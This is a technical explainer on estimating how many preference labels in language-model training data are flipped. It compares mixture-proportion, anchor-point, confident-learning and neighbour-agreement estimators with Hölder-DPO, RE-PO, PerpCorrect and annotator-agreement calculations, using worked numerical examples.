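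Ramaswamy and colleagues instead test each candidate κ by examining the unknown component it implies, G = (F − κH)/(1 − κ). As with the product reviews, too large a κ would give G a negative share of some examples. To check for this in complex data, they use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, to represent each distribution as one point, the average position of its examples in a feature space. The distance from the point implied by κ to the nearest point representing a genuine distribution is zero up to the maximal proportion and can grow beyond it. Finite samples blur where the growth starts, so the algorithm returns the κ at which the slope of the distance first exceeds a threshold.

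This method needs no classifier. Its error shrinks like 1/√n if a sufficiently smooth function separates part of H cleanly from G, a condition close to having an anchor set. On six standard datasets, with samples of 400 to 3,200 examples, its two versions (KM1 and KM2, which set the threshold differently) matched or beat older estimators on all but one. The method does worse on images. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) mixed pictures of cats and dogs so that the true proportion was 0.5, and KM2's estimate was off by 0.331 on average. They give no KM2 result for film reviews, which resemble preference data more than anything else they tested.

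AlphaMax, Jain and colleagues' estimator, relies on a bend in a different curve. It computes how well each proportion from 0.01 to 0.99 can fit the two samples, smooths the results and returns roughly the point where the slope changes most. Because densities are hard to estimate when examples have many features, it first replaces each example with a single number, the output of a classifier trained to tell F from H. Jain and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier preserves the maximal proportion, while an arbitrary score can raise it but not lower it. Suppose a classifier of product reviews couldn't tell pure praise from mixed comments. The merged type would make up 100% of H and 60% of F, so κ would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A crude classifier can therefore raise the estimate, as a lack of anchor points does.

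Best-bin estimation, which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses only the order of the classifier's scores. The developer sorts the held-out pairs by how strongly the classifier predicts the label "second". For each cutoff c, let F(c) be the share of all "first" labels that lie above the cutoff and H(c) the share of all "second" labels that do. The lowest ratio F(c)/H(c) estimates κ, but the ratio is erratic when few pairs lie above the cutoff. The method therefore picks the cutoff that minimises

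F(c)/H(c) + (1/H(c)) × [√(log(4/δ)/2n_F) + √(log(4/δ)/2n_H)],

where n_F and n_H are the numbers of labels of each kind and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. (The published version multiplies the second term by a number slightly above one.) With δ = 0.1, the example might look like this:

| Pairs above cutoff | Labelled "second" | Labelled "first" | Ratio | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
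| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 3.84 | 4.04 |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4,725 | 3,500 | 1,225 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The second row has the smallest sum, so κ = 0.25 and ε̂ = 0.25/1.25 = 20%. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses best-bin estimation in a preference-training method, summarises the rule without the margin. That simpler rule would pick the first row and estimate 17% from only 60 pairs.

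Garg and colleagues use the term "pure positive bin" for the case where some cutoff has examples of H above it and none of G. With such a bin, the error shrinks like 1/√n. Without one, the ratio at the best cutoff exceeds κ by (1 − κ)G(c)/H(c). On the film reviews, the average error was 0.011 for best-bin estimation and 0.07 for AlphaMax. In our example, an error of 0.07 in κ would change the estimated noise rate by four to five percentage points. On the cats and dogs, best-bin estimation's error was 0.176 with one network and 0.128 with another.

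Those figures are also optimistic, because Garg and colleagues used the true labels to decide when to stop training the classifiers. A developer has no true labels, and with longer training the networks memorise the labels they are given and the estimates get worse. To address this, Garg and colleagues propose (TED)ⁿ, which alternates between estimating the proportion and training the classifier. After each estimate, it drops that share of the mixture, starting with the examples that look most like H, and trains for one more pass on the rest. This reduced the error on the cats and dogs from 0.176 to 0.078 without using true labels. The method is a form of selection-based training that re-estimates the discard rate as the classifier improves.

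### Rates from the most confident examples

A developer can use anchor points to estimate the noise rate from a classifier's probabilities, without fitting a mixture. Giorgio Patrini and colleagues made this a standard method in 2017. The developer trains a classifier on the noisy labels and, for each class, takes the example with the highest predicted probability as the anchor point. The predicted probabilities of all the labels at that example estimate one row or column of the transition matrix, which lists the chance that each clean label turns into each observed one. In our example, the classifier should give the clearest pairs a probability of 80%, so the estimated noise rate is 20%. Patrini and colleagues suggest using the 97th percentile of the predicted probabilities instead of the maximum, which may be a fluke.

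This needs accurate probabilities at individual examples, which are hard to get. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that, in the worst case, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With α = 1 and 16 features, halving the error takes 2^18, or about 260,000, times as much data, compared with four times as much for an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

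Anchor points may also be harder to find outside image recognition. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that when features are lower quality, few examples belong to one class with probability one, and identifying those few is even harder. It adds that methods that relax the anchor-point requirement tend to depend on a particular training procedure and be sensitive to its settings.

### The selective-classification estimator of 2026

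De Juan and colleagues replace the single most confident example with a group. For each class, they train a classifier on half of the data to pick out examples with that label. In the other half, they look for the group with the purest labels that meets a minimum size, and use its label shares as the estimate. In their main comparison, the minimum is 1/200 of the dataset, which would be 100 pairs in our example. That rules out the first row of the table above. Of the remaining rows, the second has the purest labels, with 2,000 of 2,500 for "second", so the estimate is again 20%. With two classes, this is nearly the same calculation as best-bin estimation. The ratio 500/2,500 gives ε directly, and 500/2,000 gives κ.

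The paper says it gives the first finite-sample guarantee for an estimate of the transition matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

C(R + e) + √(2 log(K/δ)/N),

where N is the number of examples in the chosen group and K the number of classes. R is the smallest share of examples from other clean classes that any group of the required size could contain, and e is how far the chosen group falls short of the purest one. C grows as the noise gets worse. For two classes with uniform noise it is 2/(1 − 2ε), or 3.3 at 20% noise. R is zero if there are enough anchor points, but the bound still holds when there are none, with R then setting how large the error can be. The theory assumes that flips depend only on the clean class and that the correct label is the likeliest one.

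This bound applies to a group chosen without using the labels in the estimate. The two practical algorithms use those labels to choose the group, so they have different bounds. The first ranks examples by a score and tries every cutoff. With 2,500 pairs accepted out of 10,000 and δ = 5%, its sampling term is about 2.6, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The second trains a separate classifier for each of about 20 penalties on leaving examples out. Its sampling term is about 0.07, but the algorithm took up to 43 times as long to run.

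In tests, both algorithms usually did better than the anchor method. De Juan and colleagues added noise to four standard datasets and measured the average error over the entries of the matrix. The table shows some of their results for 20% uniform noise. The last column gives the error from assuming that every label is right.

| Dataset and classifier | Anchor method | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Assuming no noise |
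|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, neural network | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Letter, random forest | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Satellite, random forest | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| Satellite, linear model | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

On the 26 letters, the anchor method did worse than assuming no noise, and the new algorithms reduced its error by a factor of more than seven. With a linear model on the satellite data, none of the methods beat assuming no noise. When 45% of each class was relabelled as one other class, the anchor method had the lowest error in some comparisons, such as MNIST with a linear model (0.023 against 0.033 and 0.037). The study includes no preference data or other text, and its only other comparison is with an idealised estimator that starts from the true matrix.

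De Juan and colleagues also suggest plotting the group's purity against its size. Purity fluctuates in very small groups, settles on a plateau close to the true value, and drops once the group is large enough to include other classes. If preference data show no plateau, there is probably no sizeable group of pairs whose clean labels are certain. But a plateau doesn't prove that such a group exists, since a large group of pairs with p = 0.9 would also produce one.

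### Agreement between neighbours

Another way to avoid anchor points is to compare the labels of similar examples. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) represents each example by the features a neural network computes for it, finds its two nearest neighbours, and assumes that all three have the same clean label. Any disagreement among their observed labels must then come from flips.

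Let e₁ and e₂ be the flip probabilities for the two clean classes and p₁ the share of examples in class 1. If flips in neighbouring examples are independent, then

P(one label is 1) = p₁(1 − e₁) + (1 − p₁)e₂,

P(two neighbours are both 1) = p₁(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p₁)e₂²,

P(all three are 1) = p₁(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p₁)e₂³.

The developer can count the frequencies on the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. Zhu, Song and Liu prove that the solution is unique, even with more than two classes, if the transition matrix is invertible and the correct label is always the most likely one. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for images with several tags. Two noisy tags don't determine the error rates of either tag, but three do if two of them are independent given the clean value of the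 third.

When the noise in preference pairs is uniform, one equation is enough to estimate the noise rate ε, because two neighbours disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). In our example they disagree 32% of the time, so ε is either 20% or 80%, and we exclude 80% by assuming that most labels are right.

The estimate uses all the examples, so sampling error is small, but neighbours don't always share a clean label. Zhu, Song and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that 99.99% of the groups of three shared a label when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. When the training labels had 20% noise that depended on the image, 88% did, and at 40% noise, 78% did. If a tenth of neighbouring preference pairs had different clean labels, the disagreement in our example would rise to 35.6% and the estimate to 23%. The estimate for a dataset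 with no flips would be 5%.

The method did well on real human errors. Zhu, Song and Liu paid for one new label for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and their estimate of the transition matrix had an error of 0.097. If this is the same measure as in their other tests, the sum of the errors in each row averaged over rows, then the estimated share of correct labels was off by at most about five percentage points per class on average. The independence assumption may cause more problems in preference data. A rater who always favours longer answers will make the same mistake on similar pairs, so neighbours will agree on a wrong label, which lowers the estimated noise rate.

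### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, counts how often a classifier confidently disagrees with the labels. It needs out-of-sample probabilities, which the developer gets by dividing the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has memorised the labels it checks. Preference pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same part, or information about a label may leak through a nearly identical pair in the training data.

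The method next sets a threshold for each class: the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 pairs the thresholds are 0.68 for "first" and 0.66 for "second". A pair counts as confidently "first" if the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 0.68, whatever its recorded label. (If an example passes more than one threshold, the likelier class wins.) The counts, called the confident joint, might be:

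| Recorded label | Confidently "first" | Confidently "second" | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 240 | 60 | 200 | 500 |
| "Second" | 50 | 200 | 250 | 500 |

The method leaves out the pairs in the "neither" column and scales up the other counts in each row to match the row's total. In the first row, 240 and 60 become 400 and 100. In the second, 50 and 200 become 100 and 400. The estimated noise rate is therefore (100 + 100)/1,000 = 20%.

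The flagged share is different, at 11% of the dataset, because the classifier confidently contradicts 60 + 50 = 110 labels. Some removal rules in confident learning discard exactly these 110 pairs. Others use the scaled counts and discard the 200 pairs on which the classifier most favours the opposite label. The scaling assumes that flips are as common among the pairs in the "neither" column as among the rest.

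Setting a separate threshold for each class makes the method fairly robust, because if a classifier gives "first" too high a probability everywhere, the threshold for "first" rises too. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the estimate is right, apart from rounding, if the predicted probabilities are the same for all examples of a clean class and equal the true noise rates, a condition that makes every example an anchor point. They also show that the estimate is still right when predictions for individual examples are wrong, as long as those predictions stay on the right side of the thresholds. Zhu, Song and Liu object that confident learning still depends on a good fit to the noisy labels and so has much the same limitations as anchor methods.

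### Splitting the training losses

The last family of methods needs only the loss of each example early in training. These methods rely on the memorisation effect that Li and colleagues describe, in which deep networks learn examples with clean labels before those with wrong ones. Flipped examples should therefore still have high losses partway through training.

If the better response in a preference pair has a reward m higher than the other, the loss is −log σ(m) when the label is right and −log σ(−m) when it is flipped, a difference of exactly m. When m is 3, the two losses are 0.05 and 3.05, which are easy to tell apart. When m is 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.97, and many other pairs with clean labels will have losses in that range.

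The developer fits two overlapping curves to the histogram of losses, one for low losses and one for high losses. Eric Arazo and colleagues used beta distributions in 2019, and DivideMix, a training method from 2020, uses normal distributions. The fit starts from a guess at ε and gives each pair a probability of belonging to the high-loss group:

w = ε f_high(ℓ)/[ε f_high(ℓ) + (1 − ε) f_low(ℓ)],

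where ℓ is the pair's loss and f_high and f_low are the two curves. If ε is 0.2 and the high-loss curve is six times as high as the low-loss curve at ℓ, then w = 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The average of w over all pairs becomes the new ε. The algorithm refits the curves with these weights and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The final ε is the estimated noise rate, and w doubles as a suspicion score.

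This takes little extra compute, because training produces the losses anyway. But the estimate depends on when the developer measures the losses and on the shape of the curves. A fit with two components always returns two groups, even if the losses form only one.

### Bad classifiers and hard examples

In our example, an accurate classifier gives the clearest pairs odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If an overconfident classifier squared all the odds, these pairs would get 16 to 1, or 94%, and the anchor method would estimate 6% noise instead of 20%. If an underconfident one took square roots, they would get 2 to 1, and the estimate would be 33%. All three classifiers rank the pairs in the same order, so best-bin estimation and the first algorithm of de Juan and colleagues would return 20% each time.

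Overfitting can also change how the classifier ranks the pairs. A network that has memorised its training labels gives nearly all of them a high probability, so the flipped pairs no longer have high losses and the loss-splitting method underestimates the noise rate. Scoring only held-out pairs avoids this problem, but a classifier trained on wrong labels may still rank those pairs badly.

Even a perfect classifier can't separate flips from close calls. If p in the earlier dataset were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and there were no flips, the anchor method and the mixture proportion estimators would still return 10%, the rate at which clean labels disagree on the clearest pairs. They would do so even with unlimited data and the exact value of q for each pair, and with neighbouring pairs having the same q.

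Confident learning and neighbour agreement do worse because they use more than the clearest pairs. The thresholds in confident learning are 0.61, and the pairs above each threshold have an average probability of 0.75, so about 25% of their labels count as wrong. The neighbour method returns one half minus the standard deviation of q, which is 27%. Higher losses are steadily rarer, with no second peak, so the result of splitting the pairs by loss depends entirely on the curves the developer chose.

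The final table adds the estimates for the same dataset after uniform noise has flipped 15% of the labels.

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | Estimate with no flips | Estimate with 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture proportion (kernel, AlphaMax, best bin) | Both groups of labels, with a kernel or classifier | Irreducibility | 10% | 22% |
| Most confident examples | Accurate probabilities | Anchor points | 10% | 22% |
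| Selective classification | A classifier that finds a pure group | A large enough group of nearly certain pairs | 10% | 22% |
| Neighbour agreement | Features that place similar pairs together | Neighbours share a clean label and have independent flips | 27% | 34% |
| Confident learning | Out-of-sample probabilities | Predictions fall on the right side of the thresholds | 25% | 33% |
| Two-component loss fit | Losses from early in training | Clean and flipped labels form two groups of losses | Depends on the curves | Depends on the curves |

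## How do methods built for preference data estimate it?

Three methods for preference data use the language model itself, whereas the general-purpose methods start from a finished classifier. Hölder-DPO changes the training loss so that flipped pairs have little effect, RE-PO estimates during training how reliable the labels are, and PerpCorrect compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses. Like the general-purpose methods, each relies on an assumption about the clean preferences, in this case about how the trained model separates right labels from wrong ones.

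### A loss that ignores flips

Fujisawa and colleagues built Hölder-DPO on the ε-contamination model, a mixture of clean and flipped pairs. Let g be the model's reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let s = σ(g) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. DPO minimises the average of −log s. Hölder-DPO minimises the average of

−(1 + γ)s^γ + γs^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses, 2 by default. This loss comes from the density power divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is insensitive to outliers.

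The slope of the loss with respect to g measures how strongly a pair influences training. Its size is 1 − s for DPO and γ(1 + γ)s^γ(1 − s)² for Hölder-DPO.

| Reward gap for the recorded winner | s | Pull under DPO | Pull under Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |

Under Hölder-DPO, a label's influence on training fades as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that DPO and four of its variants, including the robust DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, do not. The proof covers the effect of adding the first few flipped labels to clean data. For heavily corrupted data, Fujisawa and colleagues rely on a further assumption, which also makes it possible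 to estimate the noise rate.

### The scale factor ξ

If flipped pairs have almost no pull, the model only has to match the clean part of the data. But that part has a total weight of 1 − ε, while the model's probabilities add up to 1. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model by a scale factor, ξ, and minimise the loss over ξ as well. For a fixed model, the best value is

ξ* = (average of s^γ over the observed data) ÷ ∫ s^(1+γ),

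where the integral runs over all possible labelled pairs. If the model has learned the clean preferences exactly, this becomes

ξ* = (1 − ε) + ε × A_flip/A_clean,

where A_flip is the average of s^γ over flipped pairs and A_clean the average over clean ones. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that A_flip is close to zero. They call this tail contamination, because the flipped pairs must lie where the clean distribution has almost no probability. The scale factor is then about 1 − ε, so the estimate is ε̂ = 1 − ξ.

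Not every robust loss allows this. In the pseudo-spherical score, a close relative of the density power divergence, ξ cancels out, so the model can be robust but provides no estimate of the noise rate. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026), which applies the same scaling idea in a Bayesian method, also excludes losses that don't depend on the model's scale.

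In practice, nobody can compute the integral, so Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the dataset. The resulting ratio is never below 1, because s^(1+γ) is never larger than s^γ. To bring it into range, they multiply it by the average of s:

ξ̂ = mean(s) × mean(s^γ)/mean(s^(1+γ)).

Their paper gives the final step as ε̂ = min{0, 1 − ξ̂}. Since ξ̂ is at most 1, this would give zero for every dataset, so the formula needs a maximum instead of a minimum.

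Suppose a model gives s = 1 to 800 clean pairs and s = 0 to 200 flipped ones. All three averages are 0.8, so ξ̂ = 0.8 and ε̂ = 20%, which is correct. The developer then sorts the pairs by s and flags the lowest 20%.

### What close calls do to the estimate

The tail assumption is reasonable for clear pairs. If the true reward gap is 5, a flipped label usually has s = 0.007, and s² is 0.00004. If the gap is only 1, a flipped label usually has s = 0.27, and s² is 0.07. Some flips mark the better response as preferred, and s² is then 0.53. In a dataset where every gap is 1, A_flip is 0.20 and A_clean is 0.41. With a noise rate of 10%, the theoretical formula would return only about 5%.

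The practical formula goes wrong in a different way. We can rewrite it as

ε̂ = Cov(s, s^γ)/mean(s^(1+γ)),

where the covariance, Cov, measures how much s and s^γ vary together. It is zero only if every pair has the same s. The formula therefore measures how unevenly the model's probabilities are spread over the recorded labels. Flips spread them out, but so do close calls. The estimate also depends on how far training has progressed. At the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference model, every s is 0.5 and ε̂ is zero whatever the noise rate.

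If p is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 across a dataset and no label is wrong, a model that has learned these preferences perfectly gives ε̂ = 16% at γ = 2. After uniform noise has flipped 15% of the labels, the same model gives 19%. This second estimate is fairly close to the true 15%, but almost all of it comes from pairs in which neither response is strongly preferred.

Training at γ = 2 can push the estimate even higher. As the first table shows, a label then has the same pull at a gap of 2 as at a gap of −2. If 60% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour one response, they pull harder than the other 40% at every gap, so the model's predicted probability for the majority answer keeps rising. In the limit, every minority label counts as a flip, and the estimates for the two versions of the dataset would be 30% and 36%. At γ = 1, the loss is the squared error plus a constant, so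 it is lowest when the model predicts the true share of 60%.

### Hölder-DPO's controlled tests

For their first test, Fujisawa and colleagues gave GPT2-large, a small language model, the first 20 tokens of each of a set of IMDb film reviews and had it write four continuations per review. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the higher-scoring one in each pair became the winner. The researchers dropped pairs with a score difference of 0.1 or less, then trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs after reversing 10% to 40% of the labels at random.

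The estimates were accurate up to a noise rate of 20% and then levelled off, though they still ranked the datasets correctly by noise. Fujisawa and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the model, which gets somewhat worse as noise increases. The formula makes this explanation plausible. If a model gave every clean label a probability of 0.8 and every flipped label 0.2, it would separate the two perfectly, but at a true noise rate of 40% the estimate would be only 28%.

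These data are also unusually favourable to the method. A fixed score decides every clean label, so the clean preference is certain, and the filter removes the pairs with the smallest differences. The test shows that the method can work when the tail assumption is nearly true, but it gives little evidence about data with many close calls.

The second test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's HH data in which GPT-4 has rewritten low-quality responses. With 42,500 training pairs, up to 40% of them flipped at random, Fujisawa and colleagues report nearly perfect estimates for two small language models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. But the winning responses come from GPT-4, so a model may be able to spot a flipped pair by recognising GPT-4's style in the response marked as the loser, a clue that is rarely present in ordinary preference datasets.

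### An estimate that depends on γ

On the IMDb data with a true noise rate of 40%, the estimate depended heavily on γ, as the table shows. The share of flips found is calculated from the two columns before it. The last column applies the formula to the dataset of close calls without any flips, again for a model that has learned the clean preferences perfectly.

| γ | IMDb estimate (true rate 40%) | Flagged pairs that were flips | Flips found | Close calls only (true rate 0%) |
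|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 21% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 24% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 26% |

The default, γ = 2, gives the lowest IMDb estimate of the five and also produced the estimate of about 25% for Anthropic's original HH data. Choosing γ = 6 would have been right here, but γ = 2 was accurate at noise rates up to 20%, so the best γ depends on the rate the developer is trying to find. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that matching γ to the true ε works best but that ε is usually unknown. They keep γ = 2 because it trained better models than the rival methods did, which doesn't show that its noise estimate is accurate.

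A developer could still vary γ to check whether the pairs fall into two cleanly separated groups. If s is 1 for every clean pair and 0 for every flipped one, the formula returns the same estimate for every γ. Estimates that range from 24% to 44% therefore suggest that the pairs don't separate this cleanly. Stable estimates would be more reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out close calls, since a model that had become certain of every majority answer would also produce stable estimates.

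The developer could also reverse a known share of the labels and check whether the estimate rises by about the right amount. That would test how the method responds to added noise, but not whether the original estimate was correct.

### RE-PO: estimating reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label is right. When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, *RE-PO* assigns all labels to one virtual annotator, so 1 − η is an estimate of the noise rate for the whole dataset.

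RE-PO alternates between two steps, much like the method that splits training losses into two groups. If the model gives the recorded label a probability s, the probability that this label is right is

w = ηs/[ηs + (1 − η)(1 − s)].

The model then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, and the average of w becomes the new η. In practice, Cao and colleagues start η at 0.9 and, after each small batch, move it a tenth of the way towards the batch's average w.

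In the earlier example of 1,000 judgements of a pair with a reward gap of 1 and a noise rate of 10%, the 685 labels for the stronger response each get w = 0.96, and the 315 for the weaker one each get w = 0.77. The average is 0.90, which equals the true reliability. RE-PO can therefore estimate the noise rate correctly even though it can't identify which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that no method can reliably identify the wrong labels from one label per pair. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), which is 27% at a gap of 1, even when the true preferences are known.

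This calculation used the true preference probability, 0.73. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1 if the model matches the clean preferences perfectly and doesn't put every pair at 0.5. The theorem therefore assumes that p is already known.

Errors in the model's probabilities change RE-PO's estimate. For the earlier dataset with q between 0.22 and 0.78, RE-PO estimates no noise if the model reproduces that range, 15% if the model stretches it to 0.1–0.9, and 22% if the model stretches it to 0–1. We can't tell from the labels which model is right. RE-PO needs no clean labels, but it needs a model whose probabilities are neither too extreme nor too close to 0.5. Cao and colleagues start from models that already follow instructions well, and warn that a badly misaligned one could make wrong labels look reliable.

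The estimates were tested by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, with artificial noise added at several rates. GPT-4o's labels were taken as the truth. The estimated reliability stayed close to the true value for a single annotator, and for two annotators when only the second one's labels became noisier. But reliability here means agreement with GPT-4o, so a defensible disagreement about two similarly good responses counts as an error.

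The other experiments evaluate the trained models. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, RE-PO estimated that a majority were reliable and a smaller group were less so. Training Llama-3-8B with these estimates raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers, from 36.7% to 41.1%. The estimates themselves can't be checked because MultiPref doesn't include the annotators' true reliabilities.

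The starting value of η also affected the win rate. With UltraFeedback prompts and a Mistral model, starting at η = 0.9 led to an adjusted win rate of 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 led to about 31%. But Cao and colleagues say that the learned reliabilities remained stable across settings.

### PerpCorrect: comparing perplexities

Kong, Xu and colleagues introduced PerpCorrect, the oldest of the three methods, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024). Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For each pair, PerpCorrect subtracts the log perplexity of the recorded loser from that of the recorded winner. A positive difference means that the recorded winner is less probable under the model than the recorded loser, which suggests that the label was flipped.

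An untrained model is no use for this. Its differences form one bell curve around zero, with clean and flipped pairs mixed together. PerpCorrect therefore first trains a helper model on about 50 pairs with labels known to be clean. Two overlapping bell curves then appear, and the developer fits

(1 − ε̄)f(x; μ) + ε̄f(x; −μ)

to the histogram, where f is a normal curve, μ is the negative average difference for clean pairs, and ε̄ is the estimated noise rate. The curves mirror each other because reversing a label changes the sign of its difference. The helper model next trains on the pairs that look most clearly clean and, after reversing their labels, on those that look most clearly flipped. Repeating this pulls the curves apart. In the end, PerpCorrect reverses every label beyond the point where the curves cross, instead of discarding the pair.

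The area where the curves overlap estimates how much noise remains after this correction. If the curves are centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and ε̄ is 20%, they cross at 0.35 and the overlap is 1.7%. Developers can pass the overlap to a training loss that needs a noise rate, but it is different from ε̄, the rate in the original data.

The estimate ε̄ depends on the curves being normal. The average difference over the dataset is (1 − 2ε̄)μ, so an average of −1.2 is consistent with μ = −2 and 20% noise, μ = −1.5 and 10% noise, or μ = −1.2 and no noise. Only the shape of the histogram can distinguish these cases. A dataset that mixes very easy pairs with nearly tied ones may not produce a bell curve even when every label is clean, and the fit could then count part of the deviation as noise.

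Kong and colleagues randomly reversed 10% to 40% of the labels in Golden HH and OASST1, the OpenAssistant dataset. Their main measure was reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model orders correctly. At 40% noise on Golden HH, PerpCorrect raised Llama2-7B's reward accuracy from 53% to 95%. On OASST1, it raised Phi-2's from 52% to 68%. Accuracy on Golden HH at 40% noise was 81% with 10 clean pairs, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. These results show that the corrections were useful, but they don't measure the error in ε̄.

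### Why random flips are the easiest test

A method can train a good model without estimating the noise rate correctly. Luo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback labels and tested PLC-DPO, a method that mixes each label with its reverse. At all three noise rates, PLC-DPO gave the reverse labels an average weight of 10% to 12%, and it put no more of that weight on the flipped pairs than chance would. Yet the resulting models won about 54% of comparisons against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The gains from RE-PO and PerpCorrect are therefore weak evidence that their noise estimates are accurate.

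Counting suspicious labels doesn't reliably show how many are corrupted. In the same experiment, Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others, so the flagged share rose only from about 14% to 18% while the share of reversed labels tripled. RW-DPO did far better in simulations where only very clear pairs had flipped labels, flagging 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean pairs.

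Reversing labels in a real dataset also adds to any errors already there. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, randomly reversing 20% would bring the noise rate to 26%. An estimate of 20% would look perfect to a researcher who assumed the original labels were clean.

Even so, random flips suit all three methods. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, most labels on similar pairs still match what careful judges prefer. A model that learns the majority pattern therefore learns the right preferences, and the flips stand out because they contradict it. Random flips also keep PerpCorrect's two curves symmetrical, because clean and flipped pairs have the same mix of content.

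These methods can miss systematic errors, as the neighbour method can. If judges always choose the longer response, and that response is worse in 20% of pairs, a model that learns this rule will match every label. Hölder-DPO and RE-PO would then both estimate a noise rate near zero instead of 20%. PerpCorrect's clean pairs could reveal the problem, but only if the shorter response was better in enough of them.

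In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the preferences that DPO learned and the true ones. The angle was about 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 with random flips, and 0.59 with flips that depended on an irrelevant feature of the pair. FA-DPO, which predicts the flip probability from features of the pair, and CleanRM, which uses a small set of clean labels, address the harder case of feature-dependent flips.

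## How far do repeated labels and audits settle the rate?

With one label per pair, every estimate of the noise rate ε depends on assumptions about what the clean preferences look like. Developers can rely less on those assumptions if they ask several people to judge the same pairs, or ask judges they trust to check a sample.

### Two labels per pair

Suppose two people label each pair independently, every pair has one right answer, and each label is wrong with probability ε. The labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

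a = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Solving for ε, and assuming that it is below one half, gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

If the two people agree on 73% of the pairs, ε is about 0.16. If they agree on 63%, it is about 0.245. The calculation needs no reward model, and only a sample of the pairs needs a second label.

Several preference datasets come with usable agreement rates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives one rate for the labellers who produced the training data and one for a separate group. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives rates for hired labellers and researchers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, gives the agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.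 The table applies the formula to these rates and to the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | ε from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT training labellers, with each other | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT separate group, with each other | 77.3% | 13% |
| Summary labellers, with each other | 72% | 17% |
| Summary researchers, hardest comparisons | 65% | 23% |
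| Summary researchers, easiest comparisons | 80% | 11% |
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers, with researchers | 63% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot users, with themselves three days later | 68.0% | 20% |

The InstructGPT labellers' rate has a margin of 1.5 points, which puts ε between about 15% and 18%. The retest covers only 75 comparisons, so sampling error alone could put its estimate anywhere from 12% to 31%.

The HH-RLHF estimate assumes that researchers and crowdworkers make equally many errors. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, then

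2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

When the crowdworkers and researchers agree on 63% of the pairs, the crowdworkers' error rate is 37% if the researchers never err and 34% if the researchers err on 10% of the pairs.

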